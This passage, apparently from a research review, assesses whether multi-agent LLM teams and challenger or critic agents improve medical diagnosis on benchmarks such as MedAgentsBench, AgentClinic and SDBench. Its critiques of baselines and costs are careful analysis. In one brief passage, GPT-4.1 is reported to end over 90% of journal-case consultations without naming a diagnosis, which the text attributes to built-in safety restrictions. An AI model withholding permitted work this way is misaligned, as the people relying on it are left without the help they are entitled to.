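| Humanity's Last Exam, images | 58 | 10.3%, 15.5% | 2,129, 20,022 | 5.1, 13.4 |
| AgentClinic, exam cases | 214 | 51.4%, 60.3% | 14,576, 168,957 | 32.2, 68.9 |
| AgentClinic, hospital cases | 200 | 21.0%, 28.0% | 14,885, 184,227 | 25.0, 102.2 |
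| AgentClinic, journal cases, image at the start | 120 | 25.0%, 27.5% | 25,136, 206,124 | 28.8, 88.9 |
| AgentClinic, journal cases, image on request | 120 | 30.0%, 29.2% | 17,055, 209,535 | 28.9, 71.1 |

OpenManus scored higher in six of the seven comparisons, but only the MedAgentsBench difference was statistically significant. On the image questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the difference was nine correct answers to six. Choosing the best version of OpenManus also makes the system look better. Without medical prompts, it scored 48.1% on the AgentClinic exam cases, below Llama-4 alone.

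OpenManus's significant gain of 7 percentage points on MedAgentsBench took about 106 times as many tokens as a single answer from Llama-4. With that many tokens, Llama-4 could have answered each question 100 times and the most common answer could have been chosen, but Liu and colleagues did not test this. They tested GPT-4.1, which scored 28.8% with a single answer of 274 tokens. OpenManus's lead over GPT-4.1 was not significant, so switching from Llama-4 to GPT-4.1 would have brought most of the improvement with about a hundredth of the tokens.

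A single model can also do badly for reasons unrelated to medicine. GPT-4.1 scored only 1.4% on the AgentClinic exam cases, and on the journal cases it ended more than 90% of consultations without naming a diagnosis. Liu and colleagues attribute this to safety restrictions that OpenAI built into the model. Outscoring such a baseline would not show that a team reasons better.

The researchers also read the agents' reasoning in the AgentClinic exam and hospital cases and counted two kinds of hallucination: replies the patient never gave and results of tests nobody had requested. On the 214 exam cases, the unmodified OpenManus produced 728 hallucinations, with at least one in 97% of cases. A filter blocked 532, but at least one got through in 70% of cases. A version with medical prompts and more encouragement to use tools produced 461, and at least one got through in 36% of cases. On the hospital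 cases, hallucinations fell from 788 to 525, and the share of cases affected fell from 69% to 34%.

The article's headline figure, that safeguards dealt with 89.9% of hallucinations, compares the hallucinations remaining in the improved version with the total in the unmodified one. Within the improved version, the filter blocked 814 of 986 hallucinations (83%). Accuracy did not differ significantly between cases with and without unblocked hallucinations. The counts cover only the agent systems, so they cannot show whether Llama-4 alone would have invented fewer facts.

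Even where OpenManus did better, teamwork may not be the reason. On the AgentClinic exam cases, the best version made 2,049 web searches, which could have supplied facts that Llama-4 had never learned. The searches could also have returned the exam questions themselves, because they come from MedQA, which is public.

The same difficulty affects *MAP*, which presents a team for diagnosing hospital inpatients. The team was right in 78.1% of cases, compared with 49.3% for the small model LLaMA3-8B and 55.8% for the best specialised medical model. This is one of the largest gains for any team, but *MAP* attributes it mainly to a component that reviews the patient's record, one trained for the task, and one that provides expert guidance. A single model with the same training and guidance would be the right comparison for judging what the discussion contributed.

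### The best evidence for teams

A gain is easier to attribute to discussion when the agents run on one model, use no tools and still beat a vote. Shaikh, Jeelani-Shaikh and colleagues (2025) report such a result in *Collaborative intelligence in AI*. Five copies of GPT-4 answered 325 sample questions from the US medical licensing exam. When they disagreed, a facilitator running on the same model summarised their arguments and asked a question about the point in dispute. The five then answered again, repeating the process until they agreed.

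The council answered 308 questions correctly, or 94.7%. A majority vote on the first answers was right on 298, or 91.7%. In 65 cases the council had to discuss the question. The first majority had been right on 46 of these, and discussion lost only 2. It had been wrong on 19, and discussion corrected 10. (This breakdown implies a net gain of eight questions, while the totals imply ten.)

In the formula for challengers, b was therefore 0.04 and ac was 0.53. Both are far better than the respective values of 0.32 and 0.09 estimated from Tran and Kiela's error counts. The facilitator's questions may be part of the reason, since they directed the agents to the disputed fact. In one example, the agents disagreed about how pressure sensors in the neck respond when a person lies down, and the facilitator asked about that response.

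The evidence for the gain comes from a small number of questions. The odds of correcting a wrong majority answer were 5 times the odds of spoiling a correct one, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 22.8. The vote also used less computation than the council, which took three to seven minutes on most questions and 15 minutes on some. Discussions that ended in the right answer lasted an average of 2.9 rounds, so the five agents wrote about 15 answers, in addition to the facilitator's summaries. A vote over 15 answers would have matched the council's computation more closely. It would probably have corrected some questions that GPT-4 usually gets right but three of the first five copies happened to get wrong. It would not have helped on questions where GPT-4's most common answer is wrong.

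The council never reached the correct answer unless at least one agent had given it in the first round. Shaikh and colleagues conclude that a council needs diverse reasoning. But every first answer was wrong on only ten questions, and on seven of those all five agents chose the same wrong option, so no discussion took place. The evidence that discussion cannot produce a new answer therefore comes from three questions. It still agrees with the larger pattern in Tran and Kiela's data, where the correct answer rarely appeared anywhere in the reasoning when both systems failed.

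A team showed a larger gain on rare diseases, where a single model has more room to improve. In 2025 Chen and colleagues published the Multi-Agent Conversation framework, in which four doctor agents discuss a case and a supervisor coordinates them. They tested it on 302 cases from published clinical reports, covering 33 categories of rare disease. According to *A Review of Multi-Agent AI Systems for Biological and Clinical Data Analysis*, the team's leading diagnosis was right in 34.11% of cases when given only the information from a first consultation. GPT-4 alone was right in 19.65% and GPT-3.5 in 16.23%. *CPS-Net (Collaborating Physicians in Silico Network)* also reports that the team ran on GPT-4 and that 78.26% of its recommendations for further tests were helpful.

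This team is usually compared with one answer from GPT-4, but the case for it is stronger because it also outperformed step-by-step reasoning and a vote over reasoned answers, as Almasoud notes. Both methods give a single model more computation, although a vote uses as much as the team only if it includes enough answers. A gain of more than 14 points on 302 cases is also too large to attribute to luck on a few questions.

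Yet the advantage nearly disappeared when Almasoud tested a newer model on the same 302 cases. GPT-5.1 scored 48.5% alone and 49.8% as a panel, a difference equivalent to about four cases. These scores include half credit for near misses, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. The panel was also simpler than Chen and colleagues' conversation. One explanation is that GPT-5.1 could recall alone what GPT-4 recalled only after prompting from several roles. Some of the published cases may also have been in GPT-5.1's training data.

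In *Social Chain of Thought*, Coburn, Sanner and Silver (2026) made the most direct attempt to rule out computation as the explanation. They used 570 short cases, each with a reference list of two to seven plausible diagnoses. For each case, the model invents five specialists, who list diagnoses separately, challenge and defend them, and vote. Finally, the specialists add any dangerous disease they may have missed.

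The researchers measured recall, the share of reference diagnoses that the system named, and precision, the share of the system's diagnoses that were on the reference list. The F1 score combines the two and is high only when both are high. To match five agents working through seven stages, they asked a single model for 35 separate answers and merged them by vote. The table shows the results for Qwen-2.5-32B, an open model from 2024.

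| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 0.531 | 0.472 | 0.493 |
| 35 answers merged by vote | 0.537 | 0.403 | 0.454 |
| 35 answers and a judge | 0.499 | 0.447 | 0.465 |
| One agent in all seven stages | 0.476 | 0.580 | 0.509 |
| Three agents | 0.562 | 0.533 | 0.529 |
| Five agents | 0.607 | 0.509 | 0.531 |

The five-agent team found more of the reference diagnoses than the 35 separate answers and listed fewer wrong ones. However, the comparison equalises the number of answers but not the number of tokens. The team's prompts contain the other agents' messages, and its debating stage has three parts. The vote is also a surprisingly weak baseline, because merging 35 answers gave a lower F1 score than one answer, whereas merging doctors' ranked lists substantially improved accuracy in Barnett and colleagues' study. A better merging rule might have narrowed the team's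 lead.

With newer models, the team mostly increased recall but lowered precision. For GPT-5.4 nano, recall rose from 0.488 to 0.608, while precision fell from 0.428 to 0.357 and F1 from 0.450 to 0.431. F1 also fell slightly for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, although the team runs for those two models covered only 100 cases. A longer list of diagnoses can help if it includes a dangerous disease that a doctor would otherwise overlook, but it also includes more incorrect diagnoses and possibly leads to more unnecessary tests.

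Coburn and colleagues argue that the team helps most on hard cases. Across four models, a single answer missed every reference diagnosis in an average of 89 cases, and the team found at least one in 48 of them. But they selected these cases because the single answer had failed. Answers vary from run to run, so a second single answer would also have found a reference diagnosis in some of them. The same selection may exaggerate the team's losses on the easiest cases, where its precision fell by 8.3 points.

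Giving Qwen-2.5-32B agents different specialist roles made their errors only slightly more independent. The correlation between two agents' errors was 0.69 when they had the same role and 0.65 when they had different ones. A correlation of 1 would mean that their errors rose and fell together perfectly. The smallest model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, lost 3.7 points of recall when copies of it worked as a team. Coburn and colleagues suggest that it lacked the knowledge to resist weak proposals from other agents.

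### What written cases leave out

Some of these tests are too easy to separate a good team from a good model. In *The Triage and Diagnostic Accuracy of Frontier Large Language Models*, Sorich, Mangoni and colleagues (2024) gave 48 short cases to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and then to a team of all three. The team's first diagnosis was right in 47 cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone was right in 46, so no team could have beaten it by more than two cases. The team correctly judged how urgently patients needed care in 44 cases, and Claude did so in 45.

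Researchers can avoid this ceiling by keeping only questions that models tend to get wrong, as MedAgentsBench did. But if a model missed some questions partly by chance, it will get some of them right on a second attempt, even without a team. A fair test therefore needs fresh answers from the single model as well as the team, and ideally several of them.

Published cases may also have entered the models' training data. Shaikh and colleagues chose exam questions released in June 2022, after GPT-4's stated training cutoff of September 2021, but they could not rule out that OpenAI had used the questions in later training or that the original data contained similar older ones. They argue that memorised answers would not explain the gain from discussion, because the vote it was compared with used the same agents. That is reasonable for their comparison, but leakage would still distort the size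 of the benefit a clinic could expect. If a model has memorised a diagnosis, the team has nothing to correct, and its agents may defend the right answer more firmly than they would with an unfamiliar patient.

Marking free-form diagnoses requires judging whether two names mean the same disease. In Almasoud's experiment, GPT-5.1 made that judgement about its own diagnoses. Almasoud gave it the correct answer and a scoring guide, and argues that any remaining bias would affect the single model and the teams equally. This holds only if the teams phrase their diagnoses in much the same way as the single model. A team that more often gave a broad term, such as "muscular dystrophy" instead of a specific subtype, would get half credit for those answers. The panel and the single model differed by only 1.3 points, so a small difference in phrasing could change which one scored higher.

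Written cases also leave out much of the diagnostic work, because the writer has already questioned and examined the patient and decided which findings to include. The invented case mentions the knee operation, but in an emergency department someone would have to ask about recent surgery. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* reports an experiment that turned 608 neurosurgery exam questions into conversations. GPT-4o was significantly less accurate when it had to obtain the information from a simulated patient than when it read the full case. A second agent might notice that nobody had asked about surgery, or might distract the first from asking, but neither can happen when the case already includes the answer.

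## Experiments that add a challenger or critic

A challenger can lower accuracy sharply even when it runs on the same model as the agent it criticises. Almasoud tested four arrangements of GPT-5.1 on the 302 published rare-disease cases that Chen and colleagues had used. The three arrangements without a challenger scored between 48.5% and 50.0%, and the one with a challenger scored 27.3%, the equivalent of 64 fewer correct diagnoses than the single agent. Other researchers report gains, but their experiments differ in when the challenger objects, what it is compared with and how accurate the system was to begin with.

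### A critic that must always object

Almasoud's debate uses the proposer, challenger and judge arrangement, with one call to the model each for the proposal, the critique, the rebuttal and the judge's decision. The challenger must object to every diagnosis, and the proposer's second prompt tells it to defend its answer rather than reconsider it. When doctors discuss a case, one who drops an objection or concedes a point gives the others useful information. Almasoud's judge doesn't get this information because neither side is free to concede.

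The poor score could mean that the agents never thought of the right disease, or that they named it and the judge rejected it. To tell which had happened, Almasoud searched each discussion for the name of the correct disease. "Reasoning recall" is the share of cases in which the name appeared, and the "reasoning gap" is recall minus accuracy. In the hierarchy shown in the table, a resident lists three diagnoses, a senior resident cuts the list to two, and an attending physician picks one.

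| Arrangement | Accuracy | Reasoning recall | Reasoning gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 48.5% | not measured | not measured |
| Hierarchy | 50.0% | 54.0% | 4.0 points |
| Panel | 49.8% | 51.3% | 1.5 points |
| Proposer, critic and judge | 27.3% | 44.0% | 16.7 points |

Almasoud read the discussions and describes two ways the judge went wrong. Sometimes the proposer named the right disease, but the critic talked the judge out of it with plausible but irrelevant objections. At other times the critic named the right disease, but the proposer's defence persuaded the judge to keep the wrong one. Making the judge less likely to change the proposer's diagnosis would not solve the problem, because it would keep more of the wrong diagnoses as well as more of the right ones.

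The reasoning gap is a rough measure. Accuracy includes half credit for near misses, while recall is all or nothing. Recall could be too low because the search required a strict keyword match and could miss synonyms that the accuracy score would accept. It could also be too high because a disease counted as recalled even if an agent mentioned it only to dismiss it. But the finding does not depend on these details. A recall of 44.0% is 133 cases, and an accuracy of 27.3% allows at most 82 exact matches, so in at least 51 cases the correct name appeared in the debate and the judge did not return it.

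The formula for challengers gives a second estimate. Suppose the proposer was right as often as the single agent, so that p was 0.485. For accuracy to fall to 27.3%, the debate must have overturned 44% of the proposer's correct diagnoses, or more if it also corrected any wrong ones. To offset a 44% loss, it would have needed to correct 41% of the proposer's errors.

The judge may also have been unable to check the arguments, because in the printed protocol it receives the proposal, the critique and the rebuttal but not the case. Such a judge would know about the knee operation of the woman with chest pain only if one of the debating agents had mentioned it. This cannot be the full explanation, because the printed protocol also has the attending physician choose from the shortlist without seeing the case, and the hierarchy's gap was only 4.0 points. However, the attending physician's shortlist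 came from a colleague who was trying to be right, while the judge had to weigh a critique from an agent that was required to find fault.

Almasoud reports that the challenger did the most damage in the easiest disease categories, where a critic makes a clear case look doubtful. Scores out of 10 fell from 10.0 to 4.0 for allergic diseases and from 10.0 to 5.0 for childhood rheumatic diseases. However, a category that starts at 10 has more points to lose, and some harder categories lost a larger share of their score, with digestive diseases falling from 6.25 to 1.88 and infections from 3.75 to 1.25. The challenger did better than the single agent in only two of the 33 categories, bone diseases and thoracic surgery, and either gain could be due to chance because the categories average only about nine cases each.

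The experiment used one model and one set of prompts, so the size of the loss may differ in other systems. It is strong evidence against one design, in which the critic has no option to agree, but it did not test the same critic with permission to say that the diagnosis was sound.

### A critic that the agent can choose to consult

Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026) made the critic optional in *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*. Their physician agent questions a simulated patient, requests test results and submits a diagnosis. Before submitting, it can send its differential diagnosis to a critic that runs on MedGemma, Google's medical model. The critic, which the researchers describe as an automated devil's advocate, points out weaknesses in the list and suggests dangerous alternative diagnoses.

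The test of the critic used 551 cases from the records of a Boston hospital, covering seven conditions, including pneumonia and pulmonary embolism. The physician agent, running on the open model GLM-4.5-Air, was right in 88.4% of cases without the critic and 87.1% with it. That gap is about seven cases, so the critic probably had little effect.

The interpretation of this result depends on how often the physician agent asked for a critique, which overall accuracy alone cannot show. If it asked in every case, the critic's good and bad advice nearly cancelled out. If it asked in a tenth of cases, a net loss of seven diagnoses would mean that about one consultation in eight turned a right answer into a wrong one. If it almost never asked, the experiment hardly tested the critic.

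Pneumonia was a partial exception to the lack of benefit, and it was also the condition on which every model did worst. That fits the break-even rule, but only 29 of the 551 patients had pneumonia. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it is still unclear when critique helps.

Unlike Almasoud's critic, this one may have had knowledge that the physician agent lacked, because MedGemma was medically trained. It still didn't raise accuracy, which suggests that using a different, medically trained model isn't enough. The critic's advice also has to be right where the physician agent is wrong, and the physician agent has to follow the advice only when it is right.

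### Cases that begin with the wrong diagnosis

A devil's advocate looks far more useful in a study of biased cases, *Enhancing Diagnostic Accuracy through Multi-Agent Conversations* (Ke, Yang and colleagues, 2024). In the paper's first version, the leading diagnosis was right in 0 of 80 runs before discussion and 57 (71.3%) afterwards. The correct diagnosis was among the team's top two in 64 runs.

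The choice of cases shaped that result. The researchers found 162 case reports that mentioned cognitive bias and judged 37 eligible. Eligible reports described a wrong first diagnosis that their authors blamed on bias, and the correct diagnosis could not be a rare disease. The researchers used 15 of the 37 and added one unpublished case from a doctor's own experience. They cut each case off before the first diagnosis, so the agents read the information that had misled the original doctors.

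In the formula for challengers, p is 0 on these cases, so the new accuracy is ac, the rate at which the team corrects errors. Suppose the same team first diagnosed 80 of 100 patients correctly. At the reported rate, it would correct about 14 of the 20 errors. It would still lower accuracy if it overturned more than 18% of the 80 correct diagnoses, and that rate cannot be measured on these cases.

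The 71.3% also needs correcting. The case results listed in the first version add up to 52 correct leading diagnoses in 80 runs, or 65%, not 57. Repeated runs of the same case also often gave the same result. The team put the right diagnosis first in all five runs for eight cases and in none for three others, including a woman with tuberculosis whose doctors had diagnosed heart failure. The 80 runs are therefore closer to 16 separate observations than to 80.

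The published version compares three teams that all include the devil's advocate. A team of the hasty junior doctor, the devil's advocate and a note-taker had the right diagnosis in its top two in 51 of 80 runs. Adding a specialist raised this to 55, and replacing the specialist with a senior doctor who looked for cognitive biases raised it to 61. These comparisons provide some evidence about the added roles, but the devil's advocate's own contribution is unknown because every team had one.

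Ke and colleagues also gave the cases to three doctors, who worked alone. The doctors' first choice was right in 13 of 48 answers (27%), and their three choices included the correct diagnosis in 23. The cases were therefore hard but not impossible at first sight, and the first agent probably scored zero partly because its prompt made it quick to assume. The team of agents did significantly better than the doctors, but the statistical test treated five runs of the same case as separate evidence.

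In *Advantages and Inconveniences of a Multi-Agent Large Language Model System*, a published comment on the study, Bousquet and Beltramin (2025) point out that the doctors' low score left a lot of room for improvement. They ask for a comparison with a single language model, particularly one that explores several lines of reasoning before it answers. This would also show how many of the 80 first diagnoses GPT-4 would have got right if it had not been told to be hasty.

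Bousquet and Beltramin also worry that a team produces many arguments and counterarguments, which cost money to generate and which a busy doctor may stop reading. They compare this to prescribing software that gives so many warnings that doctors override even the relevant ones. They still find the approach promising, but see little evidence that it would work on other kinds of diagnostic problem.

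### A challenger that interrupts easy agreement

Some newer designs let the challenger decide whether to object. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Silence is Not Consensus*, built one to address what they call silent agreement, in which agents settle on an answer without real discussion. On hard MedQA questions, they found silent agreement in 64% of MedAgents' discussions and 61% of MDAgents'.

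The researchers' figures give only modest support for their claim that silent agreement is a dominant type of failure. If silence caused many of the errors, it should be clearly more common on the questions agents got wrong than on all questions. With MedAgents, it was slightly less common (61.9% of questions they got wrong and 64.0% of all questions), while with MDAgents it was more common (68.1% and 61.0%). The researchers report a statistically significant link between silence and accuracy for both systems, but agents may also be silent because a question is easy and they all answer it correctly.

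Their remedy is the Catfish Agent, named after the idea that a catfish keeps the sardines in a tank moving. A moderator first grades the question as basic, intermediate or advanced. On a basic question, the Catfish Agent reviews the moderator's answer and comments if it finds a flaw. On an intermediate question, it joins the specialists in a role the moderator assigns and watches for missed diagnoses, weak reasoning and hasty agreement. On an advanced question, it chooses its own role and moves between teams. It objects mildly when the agents begin to converge on little evidence and strongly when they agree quickly and uncritically. An intermediate discussion can end if two interventions in a row provoke no real disagreement.

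The researchers tested the parts of this design with GPT-4o on 100 hard MedQA questions. The last column covers only the questions the moderator graded as intermediate.

| Version | Accuracy | Discussions with silent agreement |
|---|---|---|
| No Catfish Agent | 36% | 21 of 34 |
| Catfish Agent advises the moderator only | 39% | 17 of 33 |
| Catfish Agent joins the specialists only | 44% | 10 of 30 |
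| Both, with a neutral tone | 45% | 10 of 43 |
| Both, with a tone matched to the level of agreement | 50% | 6 of 35 |

A gain of 14 questions out of 100 is encouraging, but only slightly larger than chance could easily produce. Neighbouring versions differ by one to five questions, which is too few to show that tone matters or that one position is better than another. The moderator also graded the questions differently from run to run, so the last column does not compare the same discussions. GPT-4o alone scored 39% on these questions when it reasoned step by step, so part of the Catfish Agent's gain came from bringing a weak team up to the level of a single model.

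One of the published examples resembles the invented case. A woman who is 28 weeks pregnant has chest pain and shortness of breath, and the question asks for the best next test. The moderator suspects a pulmonary embolism and chooses a CT scan of the lung arteries. The Catfish Agent objects that the radiation could harm the fetus, and the moderator switches to the correct option, a nuclear medicine test called a ventilation-perfusion scan. The moderator's first answer had already mentioned radiation in pregnancy and judged the CT scan preferable, so the objection added no new information and only gave a known fact more weight. The same kind of pressure could move a moderator away from a right answer. In another example, the moderator kept its wrong answer despite the Catfish Agent's objection.

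### A challenger that looks for missing facts

*Challenge-Aware Knowledge Recruitment with Meta-Agent Supervision for Medical Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Riccio, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) gives the challenger a narrower role. The Challenger is separate from the panel. It reads the discussion after every turn and checks the reasoning for material weaknesses. If it finds one, it describes the gap, such as a missing diagnosis or an unsupported claim, but does not supply the answer.

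A component called the Knowledge Gate then decides whether a search could fill the gap and, if so, writes a narrow query. The system retrieves 16 passages from medical textbooks and summaries of research articles, and another component condenses them into five to eight points for the panel. In some versions, the panel can also respond to the Challenger by recruiting another specialist agent.

The researchers tested these components on the 862 hard questions in MedAgentsBench. The panel started with two specialists and ran for three rounds of three turns each.

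| Version | GPT-4o-mini | Grok 4.1 Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Panel of two specialists | 18.1% | 24.1% |
| Panel that can recruit specialists on its own initiative | 16.9% | 23.9% |
| Panel with the Challenger | 20.3% | 27.0% |
| Challenger, with specialists recruited in response | 21.1% | 32.7% |
| Challenger, with searches in response | 26.3% | 35.2% |
| Challenger, with both | 23.0% | 33.1% |

The Challenger alone added only 2 to 3 percentage points, but the gain appeared in both models, and three repeated runs with GPT-4o-mini gave a similar difference (an average of 17.6% without it and 20.5% with it). Searches added another 6 points with GPT-4o-mini and 8 with Grok. This supports the view that a challenger needs access to facts that the team lacks.

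In one published discussion, the question describes a woman with abnormal bleeding and asks what a physical examination would probably find. A gynaecologist agent favours adenomyosis, in which the lining of the womb grows into its muscle wall, and a radiologist agent favours fibroids. The Challenger objects that nobody has ruled out cancer. This concern is medically reasonable but doesn't help the panel choose between the two diagnoses, and the panel settles on the wrong one. When searches are allowed, the Knowledge Gate instead asks which examination findings distinguish adenomyosis from fibroids. The retrieved text describes a rounded, evenly enlarged womb in adenomyosis and an irregular one in fibroids, and the panel chooses correctly.

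The results for Grok complicate this explanation. Recruiting specialists in response to the Challenger raised its score by almost 6 points, although every specialist ran on the same model and had no new source of facts. Perhaps the new role helped the model retrieve information from its training, or the extra answers helped as additional votes would. Riccio and colleagues did not test a simpler system with the same number of model calls. They estimate that their adaptive versions add three to five calls per turn, or 27 to 45 for a question that takes all nine turns.

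The same study tested one generalist agent in place of the panel. With GPT-4o-mini and no searches, the generalist scored 23.4%, higher than the panel with or without the Challenger. When the Challenger guided the searches, the generalist and the panel both scored 26.3%, so using a panel did not improve the best result with this model. Much of the generalist's lead without searches came from PubMedQA, a set of questions about research articles, where it got 39% right and the panel got 15%. Searches raised the panel's PubMedQA score to 36%.

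The timing of the search also mattered somewhat. The generalist scored only 23.7% when it searched using the question alone, before any reasoning. When it searched after its first answer, it scored 24.4% without the Challenger's description of the gap and 26.3% with it. This last difference, about 16 questions, suggests that the Challenger improved the queries, but it comes from a single run.

These scores can be loosely compared with the Catfish Agent's results, because both studies used GPT-4o-mini on the same benchmark, though with different prompts. The Catfish Agent's team averaged 26.2% across the benchmark's nine question sets. The model answering directly averaged only 10.8%, using scores that Wang and colleagues took from the benchmark's published results. But Riccio and colleagues' generalist averaged 23.6% without searches, which suggests that most of the Catfish Agent team's 15-point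 advantage could come from a weak baseline.

### Forced, optional and triggered challenges

The four experiments that compare a system with and without a challenger together suggest that a challenger works better if it objects only when it finds a reason.

| Study | When the challenger objects | Compared with | Accuracy without | Accuracy with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almasoud | Always | Single agent, rare diseases | 48.5% | 27.3% |
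| Zhang and colleagues | When the physician agent asks | Single agent, hospital cases | 88.4% | 87.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | When it finds weak reasoning or hasty agreement | Team on GPT-4o, hard exam questions | 36% | 50% |
| Riccio and colleagues | When it finds a material weakness | Panel on GPT-4o-mini, hard questions | 18.1% | 20.3% |

The comparison is confounded in two ways. Both triggered challengers worked on questions that the team usually got wrong, where, by the break-even rule, a gain is easiest. Both were also compared with a team, and in Riccio and colleagues' study that team did worse than one agent. A direct test would keep the cases, the model and the judge the same and change only the rule for when the challenger objects. The closest to this is Smit and colleagues' 2023 experiment, in which a debate with a built-in "devil" went from worst to best on MedQA when the agents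 were told to agree 90% of the time. That result points in the same direction but has the weaknesses already described.

An optional critic can also fail because the agent doesn't recognise that it needs help. Riccio and colleagues studied this in an existing system where agents can ask for another specialist. On 894 hard questions, GPT-4.1-mini was wrong 75% of the time but asked for another specialist only three times, while GPT-4o-mini asked 219 times. Requesting a specialist differs from requesting criticism, but a model that overlooks its own errors in one situation may well do so in the other.

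The trigger for using a critic can also come from outside the discussion. Zhang and colleagues ran their agent five times on each case, without the critic, and measured how similar the five diagnoses were. The agent made 3 errors in the 272 cases with the most consistent diagnoses and 49 in the other 279. Using a challenger on the first group would put 269 correct diagnoses at risk to correct at most 3 wrong ones.

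Even in the less consistent group, the agent was right 82% of the time. The illustrative challenger from the theory section lowers accuracy when the agent is right more than 75% of the time, so it would lower accuracy in this group too. Zhang and colleagues instead propose sending these cases to a doctor, who can examine the patient again or order another test.

In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found that people who sincerely disagreed stimulated a group's thinking more than people assigned to disagree. The study helped inspire the Catfish Agent, but its finding may not transfer to language models, which can argue for either side equally fluently. The nearest equivalent of a sincere dissenter is an agent that reached a different diagnosis before it read any of the others'.

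Dissent was sincere in the council of five GPT-4 agents that Shaikh and colleagues tested, because the agents discussed a question only when their own first answers differed. Discussion changed 2 of the 46 correct majority answers to wrong ones. If the proposer in Almasoud's debate was as accurate as the single agent, that debate lost at least 44% of the correct diagnoses. This comparison cannot isolate the effect of sincerity, because the council answered exam questions, which are easier than diagnosing rare diseases, and had a neutral facilitator instead of a critic. But separate answers tend to differ when the model is unsure, so their disagreement is informative in a way that an assigned critic's objection by itself is not, since the critic would object anyway.

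## Simulated consultations in which agents must gather the evidence

In a test of sequential diagnosis, the agent starts with a sentence or two about the patient and must gather the rest by questioning the patient and ordering tests. It decides when to name a diagnosis. For the woman with chest pain, the opening might mention only her age, breathlessness and pain.

The theoretical case for a single agent assumes that the agent and the team have the same information. Simulated consultations weaken that case, because a team that asks about surgery gets more information than a single agent that doesn't. An ideal single agent would ask the same questions, so the team has no guaranteed advantage, but real models often fail to ask for what they need.

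A bad objection may also do less damage when a test can settle it. In the invented case, the challenger's point about the fever and the shadow lowered belief in embolism from 0.7 to 0.4. Suppose a scan finds a clot in 90% of patients who have one and wrongly reports one in 5% of patients who don't. (These rates are also invented.) If the scan shows a clot, Bayes' rule gives a new belief of

(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.05) = 0.92

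Starting from 0.7, the result would be 0.98. The system diagnoses embolism either way, so the unfounded doubt does almost no harm. It could matter more if the team waits to diagnose until it is confident, because a challenger that keeps the team unsure would lead it to order more tests.

### The gatekeeper and the five roles

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) introduced SDBench, a test of this kind built at Microsoft. It uses 304 consecutive cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* between 2017 and 2025, which the journal chose because they were difficult and instructive. The agent receives a short summary of each case and must ask a gatekeeper for any further details.

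The gatekeeper is OpenAI's o4-mini, a language model that has the full case file, including the diagnosis. It answers specific questions and returns the results of tests that the agent orders by name. It refuses vague requests and does not interpret findings.

Agents often ask for tests that the original doctors never ordered. At first the gatekeeper replied that such results were unavailable, but this revealed that the real doctors had not ordered those tests. Nori and colleagues therefore had the gatekeeper invent plausible results that fit the rest of the case. Doctors who reviewed 508 of its replies flagged eight as possible problems and found none that gave away the diagnosis. However, the gatekeeper has access to the diagnosis when it invents results, so they may point to the right disease more reliably than real tests, which are sometimes misleading.

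A second model, o3, marks the final diagnosis against a scoring guide written by doctors. It accepts a diagnosis if the patient's care would be largely the same as with the correct one. Microsoft's own doctors marked 112 diagnoses independently and disagreed with o3 on five. The benchmark also adds up the price of every test, plus $300 for each visit, which can include several questions.

MAI-DxO, the team that Nori and colleagues tested on this benchmark, has five roles, all played by one model. Dr. Hypothesis keeps a list of the three most likely diseases and updates their probabilities after each finding. Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests per round that would best distinguish between those diseases. Dr. Challenger, the devil's advocate, looks for anchoring, points out contradictory evidence and proposes tests that could disprove the leading diagnosis. Dr. Stewardship argues for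 cheaper tests, and Dr. Checklist looks for inconsistencies and invalid test names. After a structured debate, the panel asks questions, orders tests or, if it is certain enough, gives a diagnosis.

Dr. Challenger can propose a test, unlike the critic in Almasoud's rare-disease experiment, which had no way to check its objections. For the woman with chest pain, Dr. Challenger could suggest pneumonia and ask for the scan that would distinguish it from a clot.

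### How much of the score belongs to the panel

Microsoft's team published results for a newer model, GPT-5, in *Science* in October 2026. Antipov's *Врачи с позором проиграли GPT-5 в постановке диагнозов* (2026) and DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) report the main figures. The table compares them with those from the 2025 preprint. The numbers of correct cases are calculated from the percentages.

| System | Correct out of 304 | Accuracy | Average cost per case |
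|---|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 239 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO on o3, with a budget | 243 | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO on o3, no budget | 249 | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels on o3 | 260 | 85.5% | $7,184 |
| GPT-5 alone | 240 | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| MAI-DxO on GPT-5, tightest budget | 242 | 79.6% | $1,303 |
| MAI-DxO on GPT-5, looser budget | 246 | 80.9% | $2,241 |
| MAI-DxO on GPT-5, no budget | 253 | 83.2% | $5,430 |

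In the widely reported comparison with doctors, general physicians who could use reference works and the internet diagnosed 36.1% of the difficult cases correctly. MAI-DxO running on GPT-5 scored 47 percentage points higher, but GPT-5 alone scored 43 points higher than the physicians. As Antipov points out, much of the advantage therefore comes from the model rather than the simulated panel.

The panel itself adds little accuracy when the underlying model is strong. With o3 and no budget, it got ten more cases right than o3 alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. With GPT-5, the panel gained 13 cases. Several panels working in parallel got 21 more cases right than o3 alone, which was a statistically significant gain, but that version made several attempts at each case and used a final panel to choose among the answers, while o3 alone answered only once.

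Weaker models gained more from the panel. Nori and colleagues report an average gain of 11 points across models from several companies, and the improvement was significant for every model in this comparison except o3 and o4-mini. This pattern fits the break-even rule for challengers, but it could also have nothing to do with debate, because the panel's instructions describe how to work through a case and the single model's do not.

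The single model's prompt explained how to ask questions and order tests, and told the model to do enough of both. It did not mention prices, suggest ranking possible diseases, or tell the model to look for contradictory evidence. The panel had detailed instructions on all three. Since one model plays all five doctors, MAI-DxO is in some respects an elaborate prompt for a single model. Testing a single agent with the same advice but no separate roles would show whether the roles matter.

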